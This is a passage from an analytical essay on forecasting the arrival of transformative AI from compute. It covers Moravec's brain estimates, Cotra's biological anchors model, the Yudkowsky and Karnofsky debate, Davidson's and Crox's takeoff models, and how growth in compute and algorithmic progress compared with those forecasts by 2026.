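A computer fast enough to run a language model can be far too slow to train it, as Google's PaLM shows. PaLM has 540 billion parameters and uses roughly two operations per parameter to produce one word or part of a word. At ten of these a second, running it takes about 10^13 FLOP per second, a tenth of Moravec's requirement. A machine that just met his requirement of 10^14 FLOP per second would need almost 800 years for PaLM's training run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and about 160,000 years for Grok 4's.

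On Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations a second, a human brain performs about 6 × 10^22 operations in twenty years of growing up and learning. Training PaLM took about 40 times as many, and PaLM still fell well short of an adult in many ways.

Moravec did foresee that training a machine could take far more computing power than running it. *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) suggests that manufacturers would train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the machines inside them, then copy the results into each robot. Such a supercomputer would perform 10^17 operations a second, a speed the fastest machines reached in 2018, and could train PaLM in about ten months. But Moravec never used training to set a date, and he assumed that nobody would pay for an expensive machine to do what one person can do. David Villa, another participant in the 1998 exchange, suggested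 that a slightly larger investment might take machines beyond human intelligence and so pay for itself. Moravec replied that it would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few people believed it would pay off. AI companies now spend at least that much, because they can sell copies of a trained system to millions of people.

Cotra's 2020 model corrected this omission by making training computation the requirement. Its forecast also depends on how efficiently machines learn, which is hard to estimate from the brain's processing speed.

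### How good is the record?

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that forecasts anchored on the brain have "a surprisingly good track record". It singles out the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg as having held up well compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said.

Some of the comparisons support this. Moravec wrote in 1998 that many experienced AI researchers dismissed talk of a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable. Their estimate looks much less accurate than his, even if humanlike robots do not arrive until 2050. But other contemporaries did better. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) quotes a summary of a 1973 survey in which researchers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and longer. Those who said 50 years, meaning 2023, came about as close to the dates now favoured as Kurzweil did, and did so decades before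 him. In 1974, by contrast, Moravec thought a large enough project could have the hardware in ten years.

The choice of these three names may also reflect hindsight, since someone looking back from 2025 for forecasters who got AI right will naturally pick those whose dates fall in the late 2020s. Moravec's 1974 forecast also used an estimate of the brain's computing power, but few people cite it. The three forecasts shouldn't be counted as separate successes, because they all extended the same fall in the price of computing. Legg fits the group only loosely, since his 2009 post used the trend in computing power but no estimate of the brain's.

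Critics also question using the brain's processing speed as an anchor. Brains and computers use energy so differently that nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year a computer first ran on 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses. They may use computation just as differently. The figures for PaLM support this. It can run on less computing power than Moravec's requirement, but training it took 25 billion times as many operations as his machine would perform in a second.

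The method's clearest success is the price of computing, which Moravec forecast well over periods of up to 27 years. His belief that AI would need far more computing than his colleagues supposed has also held up. The forecast dates for human-level AI agree with what many people in the field now expect, but Legg himself does not think minimal AGI has arrived. He also predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny its arrival, so people may still dispute whether the forecasts were right after it happens. Kurzweil and Kapor did write down rules for their bet, which runs until the end of 2029.

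## The 2020 biological anchors report: how the model works

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated when a computer would run as fast as a brain. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated when a developer would be able to afford to train a transformative model. She counted a model as transformative if it would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, doubling in roughly four years. Nobody had trained anything close to that by 2020, so she worked from estimates of how much computation brains and evolution perform, and from how the computation needed for training had risen as researchers built larger models.

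### From requirement to probability

The calculation starts with the requirement, the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Cotra gave a probability distribution for it. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that this distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

For each year, she then forecast how far algorithmic progress would lower the requirement, how many FLOP a dollar would buy, and how many dollars a developer would spend on one training run. Karnofsky explains that she expected spending to reach $1 trillion and beyond, as the economy grew and AI became a larger part of it. Multiplying the spending by the FLOP per dollar gives the amount of computation a developer could afford.

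The last step compares the two sides. Each anchor has its own distribution of requirements and a weight, which is the probability Cotra gave to that anchor being the right guide:

probability by year t = sum over all anchors of (weight × chance that the requirement in year t is no more than the affordable FLOP)

If an anchor has a weight of 30% and the affordable amount of computation reaches the median of that anchor's distribution in some year, the anchor adds 15 percentage points to the total probability for that year.

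*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes the model's result as the probability that the necessary computation would be attainable in a given year. A forecast of transformative AI also requires assuming that somebody will pay for the training run and that it will work.

### The six anchors

Cotra's report has six anchors and puts the evolution anchor at 10^41 FLOP, but summaries of the report differ. Astral Codex Ten, for instance, counts five anchors and gives 10^45 FLOP for evolution.

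| Anchor | Biological quantity | Conversion to training FLOP | Median FLOP | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years | Multiply by 1,000 | 10^27, later raised to 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain speed of 10^15 FLOP per second | Model ten times as fast as the brain; 1 second to 17 minutes of experience per example | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
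| Genome | 750 million bytes of DNA | One parameter per byte; 1 to 32 years per example | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain speed | Same model as for the short horizon; 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain speed | Same model; 12 days to 32 years per example | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | All animal brains over 600 million years | None | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
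| None of these | – | – | Higher than all of them | 10% | 100% |

**Lifetime.** Cotra allowed a billion seconds (32 years) for a person to reach peak productivity. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, ten times Moravec's last estimate, it performs 10^24 FLOP in that time. She multiplied this by 1,000 because machines need much more experience than people do. GPT-3 had processed about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar about 10,000 lifetimes of the video game StarCraft. She also cited Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, who had found that human technologies typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. She called her choice of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary.

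Cotra lowered the probability of low compute requirements under every anchor because AlphaStar had not transformed the economy. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and hardly changed the others.

**Evolution.** Cotra took tiny worms called nematodes as the typical ancestor. About 10^21 of them are alive at any time, each performing perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, which makes 10^25 FLOP per second for the whole population. Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds, so the total is 10^41 FLOP. She thought researchers could probably use less computation than evolution did, for example by using smaller populations and clearer tests of success. But she did not lower the figure, partly because she might have undercounted the computation in other ways, and partly because a lower figure would have put this anchor below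 the long-horizon one.

**Neural networks.** The three neural-network anchors use the brain only to set the model's size. They estimate the amount of training from an observed relationship between a model's size and the number of examples it needs. The anchors differ in horizon length, which is how much experience the model must process to get one useful signal about its performance. A model that predicts text gets a signal after about every word, while a model learning to run a company might not get one for years, until the results of a decision are clear.

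Cotra expected models with short horizons to do a lot of useful work, such as customer service and routine programming. She thought a transformative model might also need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution presumably selected for this ability by how well animals fared over whole lifetimes, which suggested a horizon of months or years.

She also listed ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward a promising step without waiting for the final result, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A developer can split a long task into short pieces of reasoning and train the model on each one. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 used a horizon of about two minutes and beat strong players in matches that lasted about twenty minutes.

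The **genome anchor** assumes a long horizon but far fewer parameters, because evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a compact system soon. She found the anchor more plausible as a guide to how much of an ordinary model's training would need a long horizon.

She tested it on the smaller task of learning an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. With a horizon of one hour and a model somewhat smaller than a mouse brain, her neural-network formula gave about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million. If the size of the mouse genome set the amount of training, the cost would be under $3 million. Researchers had tried, without much success, to build models that learn this quickly, which she took as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

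### From brain speed to a date

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight. Its calculation runs as follows, using the central value at each step:

1. **Model speed.** The brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 for each "subjective second", meaning the experience a person would get in one second.
2. **Parameters.** In existing neural networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the model processes an input. At human speed, the model would process between one input every ten seconds and ten a second. Cotra settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters.
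3. **Training examples.** She estimated the number of examples as 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters. This comes to about 6.5 × 10^14, or roughly two examples per parameter.
4. **Horizon length.** The middle of the medium range is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds.
5. **Total.** 10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

The model would need about 660 billion years of experience, so a developer would have to run many copies of it at once, much faster than real time.

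Cotra combined full probability distributions instead of central values, and her median for this anchor is lower, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP. She assumed that a well-run project in 2020 could buy about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so training would have cost $300,000 trillion, several thousand times the world's yearly output.

A simplified calculation can turn this into a date. Suppose the price of computation halves every two and a half years, better methods halve the computation required every three years, and a developer can eventually spend $300 billion. The cost then has to fall by a factor of a million, which is about 20 halvings. Together, the two trends produce 1/2.5 + 1/3, or about 0.73, halvings a year, so the training run becomes affordable after about 27 years, in 2047.

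Using 2 × 10^35 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^34 would delay the projected date by less than four years. If methods halved the requirement every two years instead of every three, the date would be 2042. Switching to the long-horizon anchor would move it to about 2063. This calculation doesn't work for the short-horizon anchor, because training would become affordable while spending was still well below $300 billion, so the date would depend on how quickly spending rose.

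### How much rests on judgement

Cotra set some of the weights by broad judgement and got the others by subtraction. She gave a 90% chance that the compute in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, and an 80% chance that the compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, which left 10% for the evolution anchor. She then gave the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors 35% between them and the medium-horizon anchor 30%, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor.

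The running total of the weights in the table passes 50% at the medium-horizon anchor, so the overall median requirement lies near that anchor's 3 × 10^34. This is a reasonable approximation, though it treats each anchor as a single number when each is a wide distribution. Astral Codex Ten reports that using only this anchor barely changes the forecast.

Other weights could move the forecast by decades. Cotra wrote that she could see how someone might put the chance for the long-horizon anchor or something requiring less compute at about a third, not 80%. If that person agreed with her about evolution, their running total would not pass 50% until 10^41 FLOP, and the date in the simplified calculation would move from 2047 to about 2077.

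Horizon length is just as open to judgement. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty, and Karnofsky says the report's technical reviewers found this part the most contentious. A real task mixes quick skills with slow ones, so a forecaster has to choose how to average them. In one of Cotra's illustrations, some fraction of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. That changes the requirement by a factor of about 150,000, and she had no data to show which fraction was more accurate.

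Later research hasn't settled the matter. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a summary of work done at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that horizon length can't be used in practice to estimate the requirement, because it is hard to measure and because developers can save computation with techniques such as teaching easy material first. The summary describes its evidence as weak, but if the conclusion is right, there is no reliable way to set the most important number in the three anchors that carry 65% of the weight.

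Cotra also published conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares the results:

| Probability of transformative AI | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The conservative version has a median of 2090, forty years later than her best guess. By 2100 the three versions are fairly close together, because by then developers could afford to meet even very large requirements. They differ most over the next decade or two, when the exact size of the requirement matters more.

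### The median in 2020 and in 2022

Cotra's median forecast in 2020 was about 2050. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier article from Astral Codex Ten, gives 2052, and Karnofsky rounds it to 2055. These differences are small compared with the forty years between her conservative version and her best guess.

By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, partly because she had chosen an easier milestone. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Two years later she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, since this would speed up later progress. Much of that work is programming, where a model can get feedback quickly, so short horizons looked more plausible to her. She also expected useful AI products to attract more money and speed up research, and she had seen larger models keep improving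 without any major failure.

Much of the ten-year revision therefore came from a new view of what the milestone requires. Treating the two medians as forecasts of the same event overstates how much she had learned about the speed of progress.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The best-known attack on the report is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In it, he imagines arguing with Moravec, then with an anonymous forecaster from about 2006, and finally with Open Philanthropy. He thinks they all made nearly the same mistake.

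He argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have good graphs of the first, but they have no graph of the second and know almost nothing about the third. Ignorance of either the second or the third is enough to ruin the forecast.

Yudkowsky next argues that biology can't fill the gap, though forecasters use it for that purpose. Drawing a comparison with the brain's 20 watts, he argues that brains and chips differ as much in how they use computation as in how they use energy. He thinks people accept estimates based on the brain's computation only because they know so little about how thinking works in either one.

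He notes that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once, while a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slower parallel one by taking its operations in turn, but a parallel machine can't always do the reverse, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He concludes that a skilled enough designer could build a human-level mind that uses fewer operations per second than the brain.

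This premise most weakens the lifetime and evolution anchors, which convert a biological total directly into an estimate of training compute. It affects the neural-network anchors less, because their estimate of training data comes from machine-learning experiments. They still rely on the brain for the size of the model, and a larger model both takes more compute to run and needs more training examples. A tenfold error in size therefore becomes an error of about 63-fold in total training compute.

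By 2020 researchers had found that neural networks improve fairly predictably as developers use more computation to train them. No similar pattern linked a computer's intelligence to its wattage, which weakens the objection that compares computation with electric power. Computation is therefore a sensible quantity to track, but a forecaster cannot learn from this pattern how much computation a transformative model needs.

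Yudkowsky's third premise is that new methods will keep changing the amount of computation required, mostly by reducing it. Researchers seldom forget a method that needs less computation, so an estimate based on current methods will tend to be too high. His example is the forecaster from 2006, who added up all the computation in evolutionary history and got about 10^43 operations. Researchers then turned to gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors and needs far less computation than re-running evolution. Few people in 2006 could have named gradient descent as the replacement, but Yudkowsky says anyone could have expected some method that needed less computation. He therefore rejects the idea that Cotra's estimate was equally likely to be too high or too low.

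Cotra's model accounts for better methods by halving the computation required every two to three years. Yudkowsky doubts that a steady rate can represent the invention of something new. He argues that the same rate, applied to the past, implies that a developer using only pre-2017 methods could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computation, and that one using 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times as much. He finds both claims hard to believe. The comparison of Transformers with the older LSTM design gives him some support, because the Transformers' advantage was already sixfold in very small models and grew with scale.

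But this shows only that Cotra's rate was too slow, which a critic can fix by correcting the rate and rerunning the model. Yudkowsky needs the stronger claim that the decisive improvements arrive in jumps that no past rate would reveal. Go is a good example of such a jump, but chess is a counterexample, so the history of forecasting doesn't settle whether that claim is true.

He also makes fun of the date. The writer Charles Platt once observed that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and Cotra's 2020 median was thirty years away. The match is a reason to look harder at the inputs that are easiest to adjust, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, but it is not evidence that any of them is wrong. Her next forecast, in 2022, broke the pattern with a median 18 years away.

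### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of the criticism targets assumptions Cotra did not make about how transformative AI would be developed. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that the calculation treats AI as if it would come from one enormous training run, and says AI almost certainly won't be developed that way. He expects many narrow systems to become useful, attract money and data, and gradually broaden until some combination of them can automate much of science. He also agrees that computing power is probably not the only major obstacle.

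He compares the report with a climate model. Climate scientists try to include every major influence on temperature, so their central estimate is a real attempt to say what the temperature will be. Cotra left out factors that are almost certain to matter, such as the difficulty of collecting training data. Her median is therefore not an estimate of the most likely year, and Karnofsky uses the model to decide which probabilities are reasonable:

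| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

By 2060, he argues, developers could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, for models ten times the size of a human brain, and would have had forty years to solve other problems. He would be "mildly surprised" if they had not succeeded. He normally translates that phrase into 60–65%, but lowered it to 50% because he thinks such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof. By 2100, developers in the model could afford as much computation as all animal brains have ever performed.

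Yudkowsky's third premise supports these later bounds. If new methods can only lower the requirement, then an estimate based on the methods of 2020 is a kind of ceiling, and transformative AI should arrive by the time developers can afford it. This reasoning would fail if the methods of 2020 could not produce transformative AI at any scale, or if the price of computation stopped falling. The blogger Nostalgebraist made the second objection. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, Cotra's whole model amounts to an assumption that Moore's law will continue, since any requirement is eventually affordable if computation gets cheaper for long enough.

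The early bound is much weaker. Karnofsky would not accept a probability above 50% for 2036, partly because he saw no reason to expect a completely new approach within 15 years. Yudkowsky argues that nobody outside a small group of researchers would see such a reason in advance. The 2020 requirement can't rule out an early date if somebody might find a method that needs far less computation. Karnofsky is therefore relying on his judgement about the pace of research, and the anchors add little to it.

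### What would count for each side

The date when transformative AI arrives will not settle the argument between Yudkowsky and Cotra. Yudkowsky expected it sooner than Cotra did, but Astral Codex Ten notes that he allowed that it could come either from existing methods paying off quickly or from researchers finding new ones. If a scaled-up neural network transforms the economy in 2030, he will have been right that 2050 was too late but wrong that trends in computation were useless for predicting it.

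The amount of computation used won't show whether the forecast was right either, because Cotra's distribution is so wide. A transformative model that took 10^28 FLOP would fit the lifetime anchor, and one that took 10^38 would fit the long-horizon anchor. The six anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, so at least one is likely to look right afterwards.

How the ability developed would be better evidence. Cotra's approach would be better supported if AI systems gained abilities steadily as effective compute grew, without sudden drops in the computation needed. The support would be stronger if her framework correctly predicted how much computation lesser abilities would need. For example, if the neural-network anchors are sound, her estimate for learning a new video game implies that models trained with much less than 2 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute should not manage it, and that suitably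 trained models somewhat above that level should. Yudkowsky's view would be better supported if a new method achieved in one step what would have taken decades at Cotra's rate of progress, especially if the method looked nothing like the training run she had described.

Karnofsky's bounds are harder to test because he accepts any probability from 25% to 75% for transformative AI by 2060, and a single outcome can't show that such a range was wrong. If developers can afford the computation in the evolution anchor by 2100 and there is still no transformative AI, then computation was a poor guide. But he gave a one-in-three probability to there being no transformative AI by 2100, so even that result wouldn't show his forecast was wrong.

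Astral Codex Ten judged in early 2026 that no change of method on the scale Yudkowsky described had yet happened. The main candidate was models that use extra computation while working out an answer, which arrived around 2024, but it thought this change was too small to count. This mildly supports Cotra's approach, but Yudkowsky's claim was about the method that eventually produces transformative AI, so the claim remains open until somebody builds such AI.

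## How the inputs to biological anchors turned out by 2026

It is too early to score Cotra's median forecast of about 2050, but six years of data show whether the inputs to her model grew as fast as she expected. In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared her estimates, and those in Davidson's 2023 model, with figures from Epoch AI.

### The inputs one by one

| Yearly growth | Expected | Measured |
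|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | About 2.1x | About 2.6x |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3x | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Length of training runs | None | 1.4x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The expected rate for spending is 3.6x divided by the product of the other two expected rates. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, so they largely foresaw the construction of giant data centres. They did not account for longer training runs.

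The measured rates come from separate estimates and do not multiply exactly to 10.7x. Alexander's total uses 3.6x a year for the growth of physical computation, while Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates 4x to 5x a year since 2010. At 5x, effective compute would have grown 15x a year.

### Why the algorithmic estimate was too low

The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better methods to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, lists three estimates of this halving time for language models, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues. They range from six to eight months, a gain of roughly 3x to 4x a year.

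Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 system, with 44 times less computation, a gain of about 1.7x a year. She also cited commercial software whose running time on a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months for 21 years.

She then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark such as image classification but could not test their methods on a transformative model, because none existed. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Measured in orders of magnitude, about a third of her error on algorithmic progress came from this adjustment, and the rest came from using the study's rate as her starting point.

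Astral Codex Ten attributes the study's low rate to its easy target. By 2019 researchers had already found most of the ways to match a 2012 classifier with little compute, while the most advanced systems still had much room for improvement. Later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

Scale probably matters too, since some methods, like the Transformer, help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a design that uses only part of a network for each input reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of four at 10^25. A study of small image classifiers would miss most of that gain.

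The image study also kept the training data fixed, so it left out gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026) measured these gains for language models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better models improved it 3.7-fold.

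Spread over six years, the gain from models alone is about 1.24x a year, close to Cotra's assumption of 1.3x. The gain from data is about 1.5x a year. If the two multiply, the total is 1.9x a year, well short of 3x. The shortfall could arise because many methods work best at large scale, but the experiment was too small to confirm this.

### Davidson's model: AI that speeds up AI research

In Cotra's model, better chips and methods arrive at a fixed rate. In Davidson's, AI systems help to produce them. His model, which he described in his report for Open Philanthropy, repeats four steps:

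1. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It converts this into the share of cognitive tasks that AI could perform. In Davidson's best guess, AI can perform 20% of them at 10^32 FLOP and all of them at 10^36, assuming the methods of 2020.
3. It adds the work of these AI systems to human research and to the economy.
4. It uses the extra research and money to improve chips and methods and to pay for a larger training run.

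The third step depends on how much the remaining human tasks hold research back. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, which on Davidson's best guess raises the multiplier to at most 1/(1 − x)^3. On these estimates, automating half of research multiplies its output by between two and eight.

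The fourth step accounts for diminishing returns. Davidson estimated that each time the total amount of software research done to date doubles, efficiency doubles 1.25 times. He also assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could readily perform 6% of tasks, and that spending would then rise much faster.

The forecast still depends heavily on the assumed compute requirement. Davidson raised Cotra's distribution for it tenfold, because full automation is a harder milestone than transformative AI. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2033.

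He also kept Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress, cautiously assuming that efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, although most measurements showed it doubling every one to two. He estimated that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years. The later estimates of 3x a year imply a doubling time of under eight months, shorter than any he considered.

In Davidson's model, raising the estimate of the computation needed for full automation oddly lowers the estimate for the easiest tasks. This happens because the model spaces its lower levels according to the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% automation. If a forecaster multiplies Davidson's requirement for full automation by 1,000 but leaves the 20% requirement unchanged, the model cuts the requirement for 5% automation by more than a factor of ten. Investors in the model then ramp up their spending about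 two and a half years earlier, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about the easy tasks.

In February 2026, Alexander thought that AI's help with AI research had barely begun to have an effect. Six months later METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, looked for an effect in public records of algorithmic progress. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) followed seven problems, including image classification, text compression and computer chess. AI systems had contributed to two of the records, but progress had not clearly accelerated on any of the seven problems.

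In October, OpenAI published a method that lowers the record exponent for multiplying large matrices from about 2.37 to 2.25. The exponent determines how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. A single jump doesn't establish a faster trend, and public records can miss methods that companies keep secret.

### The 2025 recalculation

John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025. He replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements and judged that the best AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He started from the online version of the model, which gave 2040 as the date of full automation, compared with the report's median of 2043.

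| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth only | Late 2034 |
| 2.5% of research tasks only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The second change lowers the effective compute required for full automation. Davidson's best guess is that automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more than automating 1% of them. Crox estimated that the leading systems of 2024 had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. If that was enough to automate 2.5% of tasks, full automation needs about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson assumed.

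Crox conceded that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data. He pointed to tests in which AI systems matched human researchers on research-engineering tasks lasting a few hours, and thought that anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. He then assumed that growth would gradually slow as training runs became very expensive. His three scenarios put full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, for an average of about 2030. AI had not automated all cognitive tasks by the start of December 2026, which left about a month for the earliest scenario to come true.

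In Crox's calculation, Epoch AI's growth figures brought the date forward only to late 2034, and his judgement about the systems of 2024 brought it forward from there to 2030. Astral Codex Ten, however, attributes the 2030 date to the growth figures.

Crox also gives different growth figures from Alexander's. Crox has 2.5x a year expected and 12x measured, while Alexander has 3.6x and 10.7x. The measured figures differ because Crox uses about 4x for physical computation and Alexander uses 3.6x; both use 3x for algorithmic progress.

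The expected figures seem to differ mainly because of different assumptions about chip prices. Crox's 2.5x comes from the model's starting rates for spending and software, and in the online version chips improve only very slowly at first. Cotra expected computation per dollar to grow 1.3x a year. Including that growth raises Crox's figure to about 3.3x, close to Alexander's. The growth rate in Davidson's model changes over time, so no single number fully describes it. In his simplest version, effective compute grows fivefold a year just after investors wake up to AI's potential and 2.5-fold a year later.

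Crox described measured progress as about five times faster than the model had assumed, the ratio of 12 to 2.5. But the waiting time depends on the logarithms of those numbers. On that scale, the measured trend is 2.7 times as fast as assumed, and 1.9 times as fast in Alexander's comparison.

### Does one wrong parameter explain the miss?

Alexander argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. A simple calculation can test this. He puts the distance from GPT-3 to the required computation at about twelve orders of magnitude. With constant growth, the wait from 2020 is:

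| Rates used | Growth in effective compute | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|
| All as expected | 3.6x | 21.6 |
| Physical computation corrected | 4.7x | 17.9 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3x | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 10.7x | 11.7 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years, so on these figures Alexander is right that this input mattered most. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error in the growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude, or about three-fifths if physical computation grew 5x a year.

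Even the uncorrected rates give a date of around 2042, about eight years before Cotra's median. Her median is later partly because she expected spending on the largest training run to grow only about 3% a year after reaching roughly $200 billion. Developers have not reached that level, so data up to 2026 can't show whether she was right about the slowdown. On current trends, Epoch AI expects the hardware for the largest training runs of 2030 to cost about $200 billion, but it expects developing a single model to cost billions, since each model uses the hardware for only part of the hardware's life.

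The corrected rate is also far from settled, because the 3x a year for algorithmic progress that makes the model agree with current opinion is one of several estimates. Ho's best guess, after reviewing the published estimates, was 10x a year. If physical computation grew 3.6x a year, effective compute would grow 36x a year and cover twelve orders of magnitude in under eight years, by about 2028.

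The requirement remains untested. Alexander suspects that all three of Cotra's horizon lengths were wrong by at least a factor of ten, but argues that this hardly matters over such a long distance. With growth of 10.7x a year, a tenfold error moves the date by only about a year. Crox's 5,000-fold change moves it much further, and he made that change without seeing any system that could automate everything.

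All of this assumes that Cotra's forecast missed. The milestone has not arrived, so Alexander judges the forecast against current expectations, which he says range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The growth rates show that effective compute grew faster than her model projected, but not whether 2030 or 2050 is the better forecast.

### Moore's law and fixed growth rates

Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date from them. He adds that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails.

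Cheaper computation supplied only about an eighth of the measured growth in effective compute, counted in orders of magnitude. Most of the rest came from higher spending and better methods. These figures are a better answer than the comparison with a meteor, which is weak because a slowdown in chip improvement over thirty years is far more likely than a catastrophic impact.

The objection that Moore's law may end is much stronger against a forecast of 2060 than against a forecast of 2030. Once spending levels off, growth depends on cheaper computation and better methods, and at Cotra's rates, falling prices account for about half of it.

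Nostalgebraist also cautioned readers, almost in passing, about Cotra's algorithmic forecast because she had spent little time on it. Alexander thinks this was the more important criticism. He agrees that a model with many parts can depend on one or two rough guesses, though Moore's law turned out not to be the guess that mattered.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a related criticism in 2022. He thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for how fast computation got cheaper and methods improved, although it gave a wide distribution for the computation required. Alexander agrees, and notes that Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Alexander thinks a formal test of how much each input mattered would have exposed the problem.

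Assuming a fixed rate of algorithmic progress can make a forecast look more certain than it should. A forecaster in 2020 who thought the rate could be anywhere between 1.2x and 3x a year, but agreed with Cotra about everything else, would have calculated a wait of 13 to 23 years for twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra's conservative and aggressive versions reflected some of this uncertainty, but her best guess did not include it.

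Hobbhahn's own version of the model assumed that better methods halved the compute requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and gave a median of 2036. He had two more years of data than Cotra, and his estimate was closer than hers to the measured rate of 3x a year. But his rate, equivalent to 1.5x to 1.7x a year, closed only about a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Even a well-informed critic would have needed a wide range to include the measured value.

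### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining

Data that OpenAI released in November 2026 raise a further problem for fixed rates. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, records the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that came next. Better predictions give a lower loss.

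In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, who now works at METR, and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. The losses were measured on code from OpenAI that the models had not seen in training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

A model with constant growth predicts the opposite. Researchers have found that loss usually follows a formula of this kind:

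loss = minimum loss + A × (effective compute)^(−α)

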